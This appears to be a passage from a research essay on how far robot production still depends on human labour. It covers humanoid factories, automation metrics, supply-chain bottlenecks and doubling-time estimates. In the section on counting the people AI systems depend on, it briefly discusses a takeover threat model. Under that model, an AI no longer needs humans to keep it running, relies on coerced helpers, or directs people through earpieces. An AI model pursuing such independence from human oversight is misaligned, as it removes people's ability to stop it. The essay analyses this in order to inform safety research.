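The relevant number for a forecast of robot labour is therefore at most 921 robots, or about five a day. The Liuzhou plant could make that many in less than a week of continuous running at its rated speed. UBTech's sales must grow more than fivefold before it needs the plant's full capacity.

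### XPeng's IRON

XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, started a production line for its IRON humanoid in September 2026. The first robot walked off the line by itself. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes are automated.

The walk by XPeng's Iron robot shows that the finished machine could balance and move, but not who assembled it. Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* notes that XPeng didn't disclose an output figure or how much testing came before the walk.

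By late November, the start of mass production for XPeng's IRON had moved to January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). Gasgoo describes the production line as "fully automated". Either XPeng automated the rest of the core processes in under three months, or the description is imprecise.

IRON won't work on the line that makes it, at least at first. XPeng plans to use the robots as guides in its shops, and later for training, livestreaming and hosting. XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, said the robot's hands were still at an early stage of development and that it was best suited to stable, repetitive tasks. It might carry parts, as the Cruzr does, but it probably couldn't build another IRON.

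He also said that nearly 10,000 people from XPeng's car division were supporting the robot's development. Many of them presumably still work on cars. Even so, people do a great deal of work on a new robot before it reaches the assembly line, and a percentage of automated processes does not include any of that work. People also designed and built the line, and TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026) credits XPeng's own team with this work.

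### The Leju and Dongfang line in Foshan

Leju Robotics and the equipment maker Guangdong Dongfang Precision run a joint plant in Foshan, near Guangzhou. People's Daily Online's *Automated humanoids production line in place* reports that the plant can make one humanoid every 30 minutes and more than 10,000 a year, and that 92% of its key processes are automated. The line assembles the most precise transmission parts to within 0.02 millimetres. None of the general-purpose robots' test results show accuracy close to this, so purpose-built machines are better for this part of the job.

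People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) gives a rare description of the work inside a humanoid robot factory. A worker identifies herself to a storage cabinet, which opens for her to take parts and then checks how many were taken. Driverless vehicles carry the parts to workstations. Technicians and automated equipment assemble the arms, legs, torso and head at the same time in different places, and the work includes wiring and sensor calibration. At the end of the line, technicians push each robot to see if it keeps its balance.

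The article doesn't mention any humanoids among the workers. Driverless vehicles do the carrying, which suggests that a robot plant doesn't need humanoids even for the kind of work that humanoids do at Liuzhou.

The same article describes some of the parts' suppliers. A steel company in Hebei province, about 2,000 kilometres away, makes steel sheets 0.2 millimetres thick for robot motors. A humanoid contains 40 to 50 motors or more, which together use about 10 kg of this steel. The company went through more than 600 trial formulations to develop it. In Shanghai, a garment worker sews the outer covers for humanoids. None of this work counts towards the 92%, although a self-replicating system would have to do all of it.

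### What "92% automated" can mean

Companies choose which processes to call "core" or "key", and a count of processes doesn't measure how long each one takes. Suppose a line has 100 key processes and machines do 92 of them. If each of the other eight takes a worker 30 minutes, every robot needs four hours of human assembly. If the line finishes a robot every 30 minutes, eight people would have to work on those steps at all times.

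If the eight steps took a minute each, one person could do them all with time to spare. The company could report 92% in both cases. Labour closure depends on the hours, so worker-hours per finished robot would be a far more useful figure, but none of these companies has reported it.

### Plants in the United States

American companies have published less about how they assemble humanoids. Figure, a Californian company, reported in April 2026 that it had made more than 350 of its Figure 03 robots and had demonstrated a production rate of one an hour. At that rate, 350 robots would take about two weeks of continuous work. Engadget notes that Figure used some of the robots for internal development and data collection, so the total isn't a count of sales.

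Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in part of its California factory to make room for Optimus, its humanoid robot. *Çinli devden devrimsel hamle*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, says Elon Musk expected 10,000 Optimus robots in 2026, but that production has been slow and the third version is late. The report does not describe humanoids assembling other humanoids at the factory.

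The table compares the lines' rated speeds with their owners' plans. XPeng's speed is less certain than the others because it comes from a single article on a small technology site, *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026).

| Line | Rated speed | Yearly output if it never stopped | Planned volume | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech, Liuzhou | One per 10 minutes | About 53,000 | Over 10,000 a year | None reported |
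| Leju and Dongfang, Foshan | One per 30 minutes | About 17,500 | Over 10,000 a year | None reported |
| XPeng, IRON | One per 2.5 minutes | About 210,000 | Over 1,000 a month, then a million a year by 2030 | None reported |
| Figure 03 | One per hour | About 8,800 | Not given | More than 350 by April 2026 |

A line's speed measures how often it finishes a robot, not how much work each robot takes. If a line has 60 stations and each takes 10 minutes, it finishes a robot every 10 minutes, but each robot takes 10 hours of station time. UBTech also tests each finished robot for more than four hours, so at full speed at least 24 robots would be under test at once.

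### Humanoids at work in other factories

Humanoids have mostly done simple handling jobs in car plants too. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the earlier Figure 02 spent ten months putting sheet-metal parts in place for welding and helped make more than 30,000 cars. This is much better evidence than a film because a paying manufacturer relied on the robot, but it had only one repetitive job.

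In a newer trial at the same plant, a Figure robot moves parts from containers into trolleys and pulls the trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quotes BMW's Ulrich Wieland as saying such robots are "still slower than humans", but gives no speed ratio or count of interventions. Mercedes is testing Apptronik's humanoids for sorting and handling parts, and Hyundai plans to have its robots organise parts for human assembly workers.

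Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research centre at MIT, thinks humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is trying robots that have arms and hands but no legs. If Armstrong is right, slow adoption of humanoids would be weak evidence of how soon machines could do the work, because factories might automate it with something cheaper.

The Chinese company AgiBot has published some of the most detailed figures for a humanoid-type robot in a factory. In a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, it claims that its G2 robot takes 19 to 20 seconds per operation and succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. At a success rate of exactly 99.9%, a robot working continuously would fail about once every five and a half hours.

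In the release, AgiBot also claims a rate of up to 310 units an hour. One robot can do only about 185 operations an hour at the stated speed, so the line must have several robots, or each operation must handle more than one unit. AgiBot had run the system for only about 140 hours and puts downtime at less than 4%, which could mean more than five hours. It reports 3,000 units a shift but describes human intervention only as "minimal," although it could presumably have counted the interventions too.

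In its UBTECH filing, UBTech reports a much lower success rate, 75% in the laboratory, for the harder job of loading and unloading materials that arrive in varying positions. If a machine needed loading once a minute, a robot with that success rate would need help about 15 times an hour. One of UBTech's models also came first on the LIBERO benchmark in the same six months, which is another reason not to rely on LIBERO scores.

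Warehouse operators want robots for similar work. UBTech says it has validated its humanoids for parcel sorting and for stacking and unstacking pallets, but doesn't say how fast or how long they worked. It lists both vision-language-action models and teleoperation among its methods for industrial tasks, so people may be controlling some of the robots remotely.

Charging or replacing batteries would still leave humanoid robots most of the day to work. XPeng says 20 minutes of charging gives IRON an hour and a half of operation, which would allow almost 20 hours of work a day. UBTech has cut the time to replace a battery to two minutes on its newest industrial humanoid. A robot that works two and a half times as long as a person could be half as fast and still do more in a day, as long as it can work unattended.

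### A closure score for the Liuzhou plant

Liuzhou is the best plant to score for closure because some of its products do work there.

| What is needed | What the plant's machines do | What people or suppliers do | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly labour | Carry parts, stack pallets, help with assembly | Work alongside the robots, drive screws, do precision work | Partial; worker-hours undisclosed |
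| Parts | No parts manufacture reported | Suppliers provide parts such as gearboxes, actuators and sensors | Near zero, though a full list of suppliers is undisclosed |
| Production machinery | Make Cruzr robots, which can carry parts | Supply the arms, workbenches and most other equipment | Near zero apart from the Cruzr |
| Maintenance | No repair work reported | Presumably do most or all of it | Undisclosed |

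The Cruzr is a small example of a plant making some of its own machinery. The Liuzhou plant can build more machines to move its pallets, as long as suppliers send the parts. UBTech also makes a driverless logistics vehicle, the Chitu, but it is built at a Foxconn plant in Zhengzhou.

UBTech has started to buy companies that could give it more control over its supply chain. In 2026 it took control of Zhejiang Fenglong Electric, which makes garden machinery and hydraulic and automotive components. But owning a supplier doesn't raise labour closure if the same people go on doing the same work.

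To get a single score, we have to weight each row by its share of the total labour. Nobody has published those shares, so suppose that parts take 60% of the labour, assembly 20%, production machinery 10% and maintenance 10%. Suppose also that the plant's machines do 90% of the assembly work, none of the parts work, 10% of the machinery work and half of the maintenance, which is probably generous. The plant's labour closure is then

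c = 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.24

With the plant's machines, a fixed number of workers could make 1/(1 − 0.24), or about 1.3, times as many robots as they could without them. Automating the rest of the assembly would raise this multiple only to 1.35. If assembly stayed as it is and the machines also did half the work of making parts, the multiple would rise from 1.3 to about 2.2.

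A score for all of industry would also count the suppliers' machines. But Liuzhou would then be one assembly plant among thousands of factories, so automating it completely would hardly change the score.

### What a robot plant proves

If the Liuzhou or Foshan factory gets near its planned capacity, it will show that companies can make complicated humanoids in large numbers and with consistent quality. The numbers matter because even a robot that could do every factory job would have little effect on industry if only a few hundred existed.

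Where finished robots go is much better evidence of labour closure than how many a plant makes, because a plant could make 10,000 humanoids a year with people doing all the difficult work. XPeng's robots are going to car showrooms, and Figure has kept many of its own for development and data. If robots from UBTech's Liuzhou plant began to replace people at the plant's own assembly stations, or in the factories that make its gearboxes and motors, the human labour in each new robot would fall. UBTech and its suppliers could show this by publishing their total worker-hours per robot each year.

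## How much industrial work still needs people

Assembly is only part of the labour that goes into a robot. People also make its motors, gearboxes and chips, mine and smelt the metal, and provide the power, transport, construction and repair that all of this work needs. Machines can already do most kinds of physical task somewhere, usually in a place people built around the machine. They can do much less in ordinary workplaces, and very little of the repair work.

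### From the finished robot back to the mine

Two American studies give some idea of what machines can do at each link in this chain. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates how much of each job present-day robots can do. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) ranks jobs by how closely the abilities they require match those that robotics researchers are trying to build.

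Final assembly still takes people, even at UBTech's plant in Liuzhou. The motors and gears come from shops where lathes, grinders and winding machines can run alone for hours, but someone has to change the worn tools and clear the tangled metal shavings, as one of the Autofac's critics knew from experience.

In a modern chip plant, vehicles on overhead tracks carry boxes of silicon wafers between machines, and software decides where each box goes next. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine tasks there, and that plants still need people, including on the night shift, to fix equipment when it breaks. He admits that he doesn't know the industry well. Cotra doesn't claim to know either, and would like a researcher to find out how automated the plants of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, are.

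Mining is more automated than its rough conditions suggest. Some large open-pit mines run driverless haul trucks on private roads. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, a Swedish article on Anthropic's study, lists surface-mining machine operators among the ten jobs in which robots can do the largest share of the work. People still service the trucks, handle explosives and repair the crushers and conveyors.

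Driving jobs fill most of the rest of that list, with taxi drivers at the top. Robots can therefore do much of the work of moving ore, parts and finished machines, although a driverless truck may still need a person to unload it.

Software handles much of the minute-to-minute control of power plants and grids, while people overhaul turbines, replace transformers and repair lines after storms. Cotra uses power plants to distinguish ability from deployment. AI systems might be able to do every job in a power plant, but if people had kept doing the physical work, there might be too few robots to keep the grid running without human workers.

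Construction jobs differ sharply in how easily robots could do them. Operators of paving machines are on the top-ten list because they steer a machine along a strip of prepared ground, while an electrician pulling cable through a half-finished building works in a space that changes every day. Builders can't arrange a room around a robot, as a factory can, when the room hasn't been built yet. They can avoid some of this problem by making walls and bathrooms in factories and joining them on site.

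Every link also needs repair, and this is where the two studies disagree most.

| Job family | US workers (millions) | Match with robot abilities (Sartor and colleagues) | What robots can do now (Anthropic's study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and moving materials | 9.2 | 1.01 | Much of driving and warehouse work |
| Production | 7.6 | 0.98 | Welding, but not all the work around it |
| Construction and extraction | 6.3 | 1.12 | Much of the work of paving and surface-mining machine operators |
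| Installation and repair | 6.1 | 0.92 | Little of general repair, even in highly controlled places |

The third column shows how many standard deviations each family lies above the average occupation. Repair scores nearly as high as driving because both need skills such as handling objects and sensing when something is wrong. But Sartor and colleagues told the language model doing their scoring to assume that a robot already has each skill, so their ranking describes where robots would be useful if they had those skills. Anthropic asks what robots can do now, which is very little in general repair.

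The four families add up to about 29 million people, but many of them do work a robot industry wouldn't need, such as making clothes, delivering parcels or fixing household plumbing. The total also leaves out some American occupations whose codes didn't match between datasets, and everyone abroad who mines the ore or makes the chips.

### What robot density shows

The most widely quoted measure of automation is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) defines an industrial robot as an automated, reprogrammable machine that can move in three or more directions and do various tasks.

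About 5 million of these robots were in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) reports a world average density of 152, with South Korea at 1,066, Singapore at 873, Germany at 469, Japan at 452, the United States at 323 and China at 193.

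Manufacturing employs about 66 people for each robot worldwide and more than nine in South Korea. Robots can work longer days than people. If each one worked three times as many hours as an employee, robots would supply about 4% of the combined hours of people and robots worldwide, and 24% in South Korea.

These shares are a poor measure of how much work machines do, because robot density excludes most automation. Conveyor belts, bottling lines, ordinary computer-controlled lathes and mine trucks don't count as industrial robots. A factory could automate completely with purpose-built equipment and have a robot density of zero.

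The figures also depend heavily on how employees are counted. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea leads world in industrial robot adoption* (2024) put China third in the world in 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees. For 2024, the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) gives 166 and ranks it 22nd. The figure fell because the federation switched to updated employment data, which evidently counted far more workers.

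South Korea's robot density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 between 2024 and 2025, although its factories installed 30,000 new robots that year. A revision of the data seems more likely than a mass retirement of robots. A forecaster who treated the drop as real would badly misjudge the trend.

### How to measure coverage

A better measure starts from a list of work that no robot developer chose. O*NET, an American government database of occupations, describes about 900 jobs and 19,000 tasks. A tester could use it in four steps:

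1. List the physical tasks in every job that the supply chain depends on.
2. Estimate how many hours people spend on each task in a year.
3. Draw tasks at random, so that a task with twice the hours is twice as likely to come up.
4. Give each task to robots under the conditions a worker would face, and count it as covered only if nobody helps.

If hᵢ is the hours for task i, and sᵢ is 1 when machines can do it unaided and 0 when they can't, the coverage is

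C = Σ hᵢsᵢ / Σ hᵢ

The draw already favours tasks with more hours, so the share of drawn tasks that the robots complete is an estimate of C. If coverage were 74%, a sample of 200 tasks would measure it to within about six percentage points. Showing with 95% confidence that less than 1% is uncovered would require the robots to complete about 300 drawn tasks without a failure.

The random draw stops a developer from presenting only shirts and cardboard boxes, but it can easily miss rare tasks. If replacing a large transformer takes up 0.01% of the hours, it has only a 3% chance of appearing among 300 drawn tasks, even though the factory can't produce anything without power. A tester would therefore need to separately list the tasks that can stop production and test all of them.

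O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so researchers have to estimate the hours. It also covers only the work that people still do. It leaves out the hours that mechanical looms and diggers saved long ago, so a low coverage figure doesn't mean that machines do little of industry's total work.

A single entry may also combine very different kinds of work. "Repair pumps" could mean reading an error log, which software can do, and then loosening a seized bolt behind a pipe. To separate these, Gao and Huang (2026) used language models, with help from 31 experts, to divide 1,961 work activities into 15,817 smaller actions. On their index of automation, which runs from 0 to 1, planning and design averages 0.499 and physical work with tools averages 0.054. They studied AI's effect on jobs, not robots specifically, so the low score doesn't mean that machines can do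 only 5% of tool work. But it shows how an average for a whole job can hide the part that nobody has automated.

The need for human workers also varies by country. A mine may use driverless trucks in one country and shovels in another. The *Global Automation Atlas* rates 18,797 tasks separately in each of 124 countries, so it suits an international supply chain better than American data alone.

### What robots can do in the studies

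None of these studies gave tasks to actual robots. Their researchers, or more often language models, rated the tasks from descriptions.

Anthropic's study is the most useful for labour closure because it examines what present-day robots can do and in what surroundings. According to a Korean news report, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), the researchers weighted each task by the time it takes and the number of people in the job. Physical tasks made up 46% of American working hours. Robots could do 74% of those, or 34% of all hours.

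The 74% sounds close to the end of the road, but most of it comes with a condition. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Where robots can do the task | Share of physical work |
|---|---|
| Only in a setting built for the robot, such as an assembly line | 49.8% |
| In orderly workplaces such as warehouses, or in open ones such as streets | About 24% |
| Nowhere yet | 26.3% |

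The same workers could support 3.8 times as much physical work as they could alone if the whole 74% counted as labour closure, or 1.3 times as much if only the 24% counted. Which figure applies depends on who builds and maintains the purpose-built settings, and people currently do. A self-replicating industry could use such settings everywhere, but it would have to build them itself, using the construction and repair skills that robots are worst at.

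The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic used Claude, its own AI model, to help judge what robots can do. Sartor and colleagues cite research by Harry Lyu and Neil Thompson, which found that language models can rank jobs in the same order as people do but get the level of the scores wrong. Sartor and colleagues therefore present their own index only as a ranking. If Claude makes the same kind of error, the 74% could be much too high or too low even if Claude is right that driving is easier to automate than nursing.

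A rating also can't show reliability. A robot that has welded a seam in a demonstration may count as able to weld, even if it fails one time in ten. Scoring abilities one at a time also misses the difficulty of combining them, a limit that Sartor and colleagues acknowledge in their index. Much repair work requires combining abilities, as when a worker reaches into a dark housing, feels for a clip and decides whether it is broken.

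Cost is a rough guide to how much of the surrounding work robots can take over. Anthropic finds that robots are competitive on cost for just 0.3% of job tasks. Hand packing is one of the few cases, where a robot costs $45,400 a year and a person costs $49,000, according to El Español. Robots can weld, but welders also move large parts, climb ladders and inspect the finished joints. 최 reports that automating all of this costs about five times as much as employing the welder.

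High cost may be a shorter-lived obstacle than inability. Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, robots will be competitive for 10% of tasks in 40 years. Prices would fall by about 70% in that time. At 15% a year, they would fall that far in seven or eight years. The 40-year estimate depends mostly on how fast prices are assumed to fall, so it isn't strong evidence that robots will remain uncompetitive for decades.

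According to Anthropic's study, the amount of physical work that is beyond robots has shrunk by about 2% a year. At that rate, the 26% they can't do today would take 34 years to halve and more than 80 to shrink to 5%. But this rate is an average over a long period in which engineers programmed robots for one job at a time. If models trained on many tasks start to learn repair, construction and mining together, as Cotra expects, the old rate won't be a good guide.

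### The arithmetic of the last 5%

If people must do 5% of the hours behind each unit of output, the same workforce can support at most 1/0.05, or 20, times the output it could produce alone. At 1%, the limit is 100 times. In the 5% case, output reaches the limit after a little over four doublings, and industry then can't grow further without more workers or a reduction in the share of hours that people must do.

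Even 20 is optimistic, because it assumes that people spend all their time on the remaining 5% and that the remainder stays the same size. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that if AI takes over 90% of a job, everyone will work on the remaining 10%. Gans's example is a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and spends more time testing a strategy and understanding the client. The service gets better, but the lawyer doesn't necessarily serve ten times as many clients. Maintenance engineers might likewise use freed hours for more careful inspections, which would improve maintenance but raise output by less than the formula suggests.

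The limit of 20 becomes irrelevant when there are no people. If machines can't do some essential part of the remaining 5%, output eventually falls to zero. An industry that is 95% automated could therefore be highly productive but still unable to keep running without people.

How soon a factory would stop without people depends on how often its machines need someone. If each machine runs for an average of 1,000 hours before it develops a fault that only a person can fix, and faults occur at random, half the machines would have stopped after 29 days. Few would stop in the first weekend, so the factory could still seem to be running normally then.

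The result is different if machines can do the remaining work, but slowly. Suppose people do 5% of the hours because they are quicker, and robots would take ten times as long. Without people, a job that used to take 100 hours would take 95 + 50 = 145. Production would continue, but if machine time was the limiting factor, output would fall by about a third. Employment statistics don't distinguish this industry from one whose machines can't do the remaining work at all, because people do 5% of the work in both.

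### Rare tasks in many places

Lee thinks the remaining work will need far more people than its share of the hours suggests, because it is scattered across many places. His examples in the debate include mining, logging, climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but a person has to be on site for the rest, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies something industry needs.

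A made-up example shows how much minimum staffing could matter. If 100,000 mines, factories and substations each have enough work for 50 people, and 99% of that work is automated, the rest would fill 50,000 jobs. But if each site must have one person present day and night, it needs about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or 420,000 across all the sites. Most would spend most of their time waiting. If some faults need an electrician and others a welder, the total would be higher.

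Travelling repair crews could reduce the number of people needed, but stoppages would last longer. Teleoperation could also reduce it, since one expert could steer robots in Chile and Arizona on the same afternoon. But this works only if the robot's hands are good enough for the job, and the remaining jobs may be the ones its hands can't do. Industry could also keep a spare for every important machine, so that repairs can wait.

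In their debate, Cotra asked Lee whether an AI civilisation that needs millions of bodies might need only thousands of them to be human. Lee didn't think so and guessed tens of millions of people, though he later said he didn't know whether the answer was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Neither gave a count of sites or tasks, so the argument depends on how many awkward jobs each imagines.

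### Tacit knowledge in chip plants

Lee's other argument is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

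In this example, the people who remained would have all the dexterity they needed but would still fail for years because they lacked the missing workers' knowledge. A robot with hands as capable as a human's would have the same problem unless the AI controlling it had that knowledge.

Cotra replies that developers will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge through reinforcement learning, because automating a skilled Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. She also says that future AI systems may learn well enough not to need this training. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

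Training on valuable tasks seems plausible for chip plants. Demand for AI chips is straining TSMC, and Clara Collier, the moderator, points out that a shortage of trained workers comes up whenever people discuss building plants in America. Lee wonders whether automation would help that much. If machines already do the routine work, replacing the remaining staff would save some salaries but might not make a plant run much faster. He thinks a way to move the experts' knowledge to a new plant would be worth more.

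Collier also notes that the incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. A chip plant depends on thousands of components, and some come from suppliers too small for anyone to spend millions of dollars training an AI to do their work. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of these jobs, so her answer depends on the broad learning that robot models have only begun to show.

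Learning by trial would be slow in some industries no matter how intelligent the AI is or how fast it thinks. An advanced chip takes about three months to make. Engineers learn most lessons much sooner than that, because they measure wafers between steps and run many tests at once. But some faults show up only in the finished chip, or after a machine has run for a year. If each attempt at a fix required a finished batch of chips, ten attempts in a row would take two and a half years.

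Lee and Cotra are also picturing different situations. Lee imagines an industry that loses all its experts overnight. Cotra expects AI systems to have worked in the plants for years beforehand, with sensors on every machine and a record of what the experts did about each fault. Much of the experts' tacit knowledge would then already be recorded. It would be a good sign that she is right if an AI system helped start up a copy of an existing production process at a new site with far fewer visiting experts than usual.

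### Counting the people AI systems depend on

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, but says she doesn't know the real number. She wants a detailed map of everything that AI production relies on, showing how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes and which tasks people and robots each do. Researchers could then track how the number of people changes from year to year.

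The number of people AI systems need would matter for safety well before it reached zero. If the systems needed a million people to keep them running, those people could stop them by refusing to work, but Cotra argues that if they needed only a thousand, willing or coerced helpers might be enough. She also suggests that an AI could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. This would reduce the number of experts it needed without any progress in robotics, so the map should record what skills are needed as well as how many people.

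Anyone who tries to draw the map will have to decide where AI's supply chain ends. A copper mine supplies data centres, but it also supplies houses and cars. Economists have a standard method for dividing up the labour:

L = l (I − A)⁻¹ y

Here y is the output to be sustained, A shows what each industry buys from the others to make a unit of output, I is the identity matrix, and l is the labour each industry uses per unit. The inverse adds up the output needed from suppliers, their suppliers and so on. In the simplest case, with one industry that uses 40 cents of its own product in every dollar of output, total labour is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times the labour on the final step.

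Standard tables record new machines and buildings as investment rather than inputs, so a researcher would have to add the labour needed to replace them as they wear out. The omission is large for chip plants, which contain some of the most expensive machinery in the world.

The method assigns AI a share of the hours worked at the copper mine, which might come to only ten jobs because a small part of the copper goes into chips. But a mine can't run with ten workers. Cotra instead asks how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. Answering that requires knowing the smallest workforce that could keep each necessary mine, plant and power line going, which could be far larger than AI's proportional share.

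Robot supply chains are also poorly understood. Coefficient Giving's list of open research questions includes where the components of notable robots come from, who makes the equipment used to produce those components, and whether any component has only one producer. It says that almost nobody is connecting what robotics researchers know to questions such as self-sufficiency.

Even a good count of the people still working in industry will become harder to interpret as it falls. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do a few tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. A plant may employ a technician because it would stop without her, or because she costs less than a robot that could do her job.

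## Robot production and estimated doubling times

Production figures often come up in arguments about self-replication because robots are much easier to count than the people whose work goes into them. On their own, these figures are weak evidence of self-replication, since a company can double its output several times in a row by doubling its workforce and parts orders each time. RepRap printers multiplied quickly in this way, with people doing all the assembly.

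Some researchers have also estimated how fast machines could multiply if they did all the work themselves. Several of these estimates are around a year per doubling. But they assume full automation from the start, so we can't use them to predict when it will arrive.

### Robot output in 2025

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written by Denain and Rivière (2026) for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of five types the world makes each year and how fast that number has been growing.

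| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has the shortest doubling time, but Denain and Rivière trust this estimate least. Output started from a few hundred robots, and it is much easier to go from hundreds to thousands than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because few of the robots can do much useful work yet. If the trend continued to 2031, companies would make about 75 million humanoids that year. In their own scenario, Denain and Rivière assume the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027.

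The trend may not have slowed yet. Humanoid shipments rose 300% in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. If that increase is relative to the first half of 2025, shipments quadrupled in a year, again doubling every six months.

Human workers have increased production of other complicated machines just as fast. According to Denain and Rivière's figures, American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling every five and a half months. So a six-month doubling time for humanoids is not evidence that robots are building them.

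Denain and Rivière use such cases to estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In the most comparable cases, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge would shorten the doubling time to 5–8 months for four-legged robots and 10–16 months for established types such as arms. Wartime production is an imperfect comparison because governments could order car factories to make tanks. But a machine that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products did.

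### Gearboxes and factory staff

The part most likely to limit humanoid production is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Both figures give the same ceiling:

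3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the 2025 output, but production would reach it in two and a half years if it doubled every six months. XPeng's target of a million humanoids a year by 2030 is twice the ceiling. The real limit is lower than 500,000 because the calculation leaves no reducers for other machines. Complex hands would lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if other companies copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

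The limit set by reducers should rise, since making them requires micrometre accuracy but not clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to grow at least fourfold by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times. Motors, roller screws and torque sensors would limit production at one to several million humanoids a year. Supplies of cameras, batteries and bearings are far from limiting production.

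New factories also take time. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

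All these figures assume that people run the factories, which would need surprisingly few workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. The estimate excludes everyone who makes the parts and is based on staffing levels at battery and car plants. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at its humanoid factory in the United States to make up to 10,000 robots a year, or about 100 hours of work per robot. Even at that rate, a million workers could assemble 20 million humanoids a year.

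Humanoid output could therefore grow more than 600-fold without any robot labor. Robots that helped build factories and make reducers would speed up this growth, but Denain and Rivière mostly leave that effect out because it would begin only after companies had deployed many capable robots.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In a note for Forethought on what happens when robots do take part, Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of an automated industry into three stages.

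In **AI-directed human labour**, AI systems tell people what to do, for example by watching them through cameras and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double as people who lose office jobs move into manual work. Together, these changes would multiply today's physical output by 12, which they round down to about ten.

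**Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines gradually replace people until the machines can make more of themselves without human help. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill, calls this the stage of "autonomous replicators".

**Nanotechnology.** Machines shrink, because small things are faster to build, and eventually work at the scale of atoms.

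Only the robot factories count as a self-replicating robot industry. But AI-directed human labour matters when interpreting the evidence, because better management could raise factory output tenfold without any progress in robotics.

### Estimating the doubling time from factory data

To estimate how fast autonomous factories could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar start with what American factories own and what they produce. Value added is the worth of a factory's output minus the materials and services it buys. In 2022, manufacturers had physical capital worth 5.4 and value added of 2.6, so if all that output were new factories and machines, they would need

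5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce as much capital as they already had.

The note gives both figures in billions of dollars, but the unit must be trillions; the error doesn't affect the ratio. The table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry*, in the *Economic Report of the President* (2025), lists manufacturing value added of $1,970.5 billion in 2013, and Opportimes (2026), citing Commerce Department data, gives $2,650 billion for 2022.

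Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Factories take time to build, and labour makes up very roughly half the cost of new capital, both of which would lengthen the doubling time. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh these effects. They also expect AI systems to run factories so much better than people that the doubling time falls by a factor of two to four, and conclude that it would be about a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the adjustment for better management, which is a guess.

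The ratio also covers only manufacturing. Making a new machine takes metal and power, so copying the whole system means copying mines and power stations too, and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output.

### Estimating it from the price of a robot

Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night works three times as many hours, and they assume that good AI direction would make it twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

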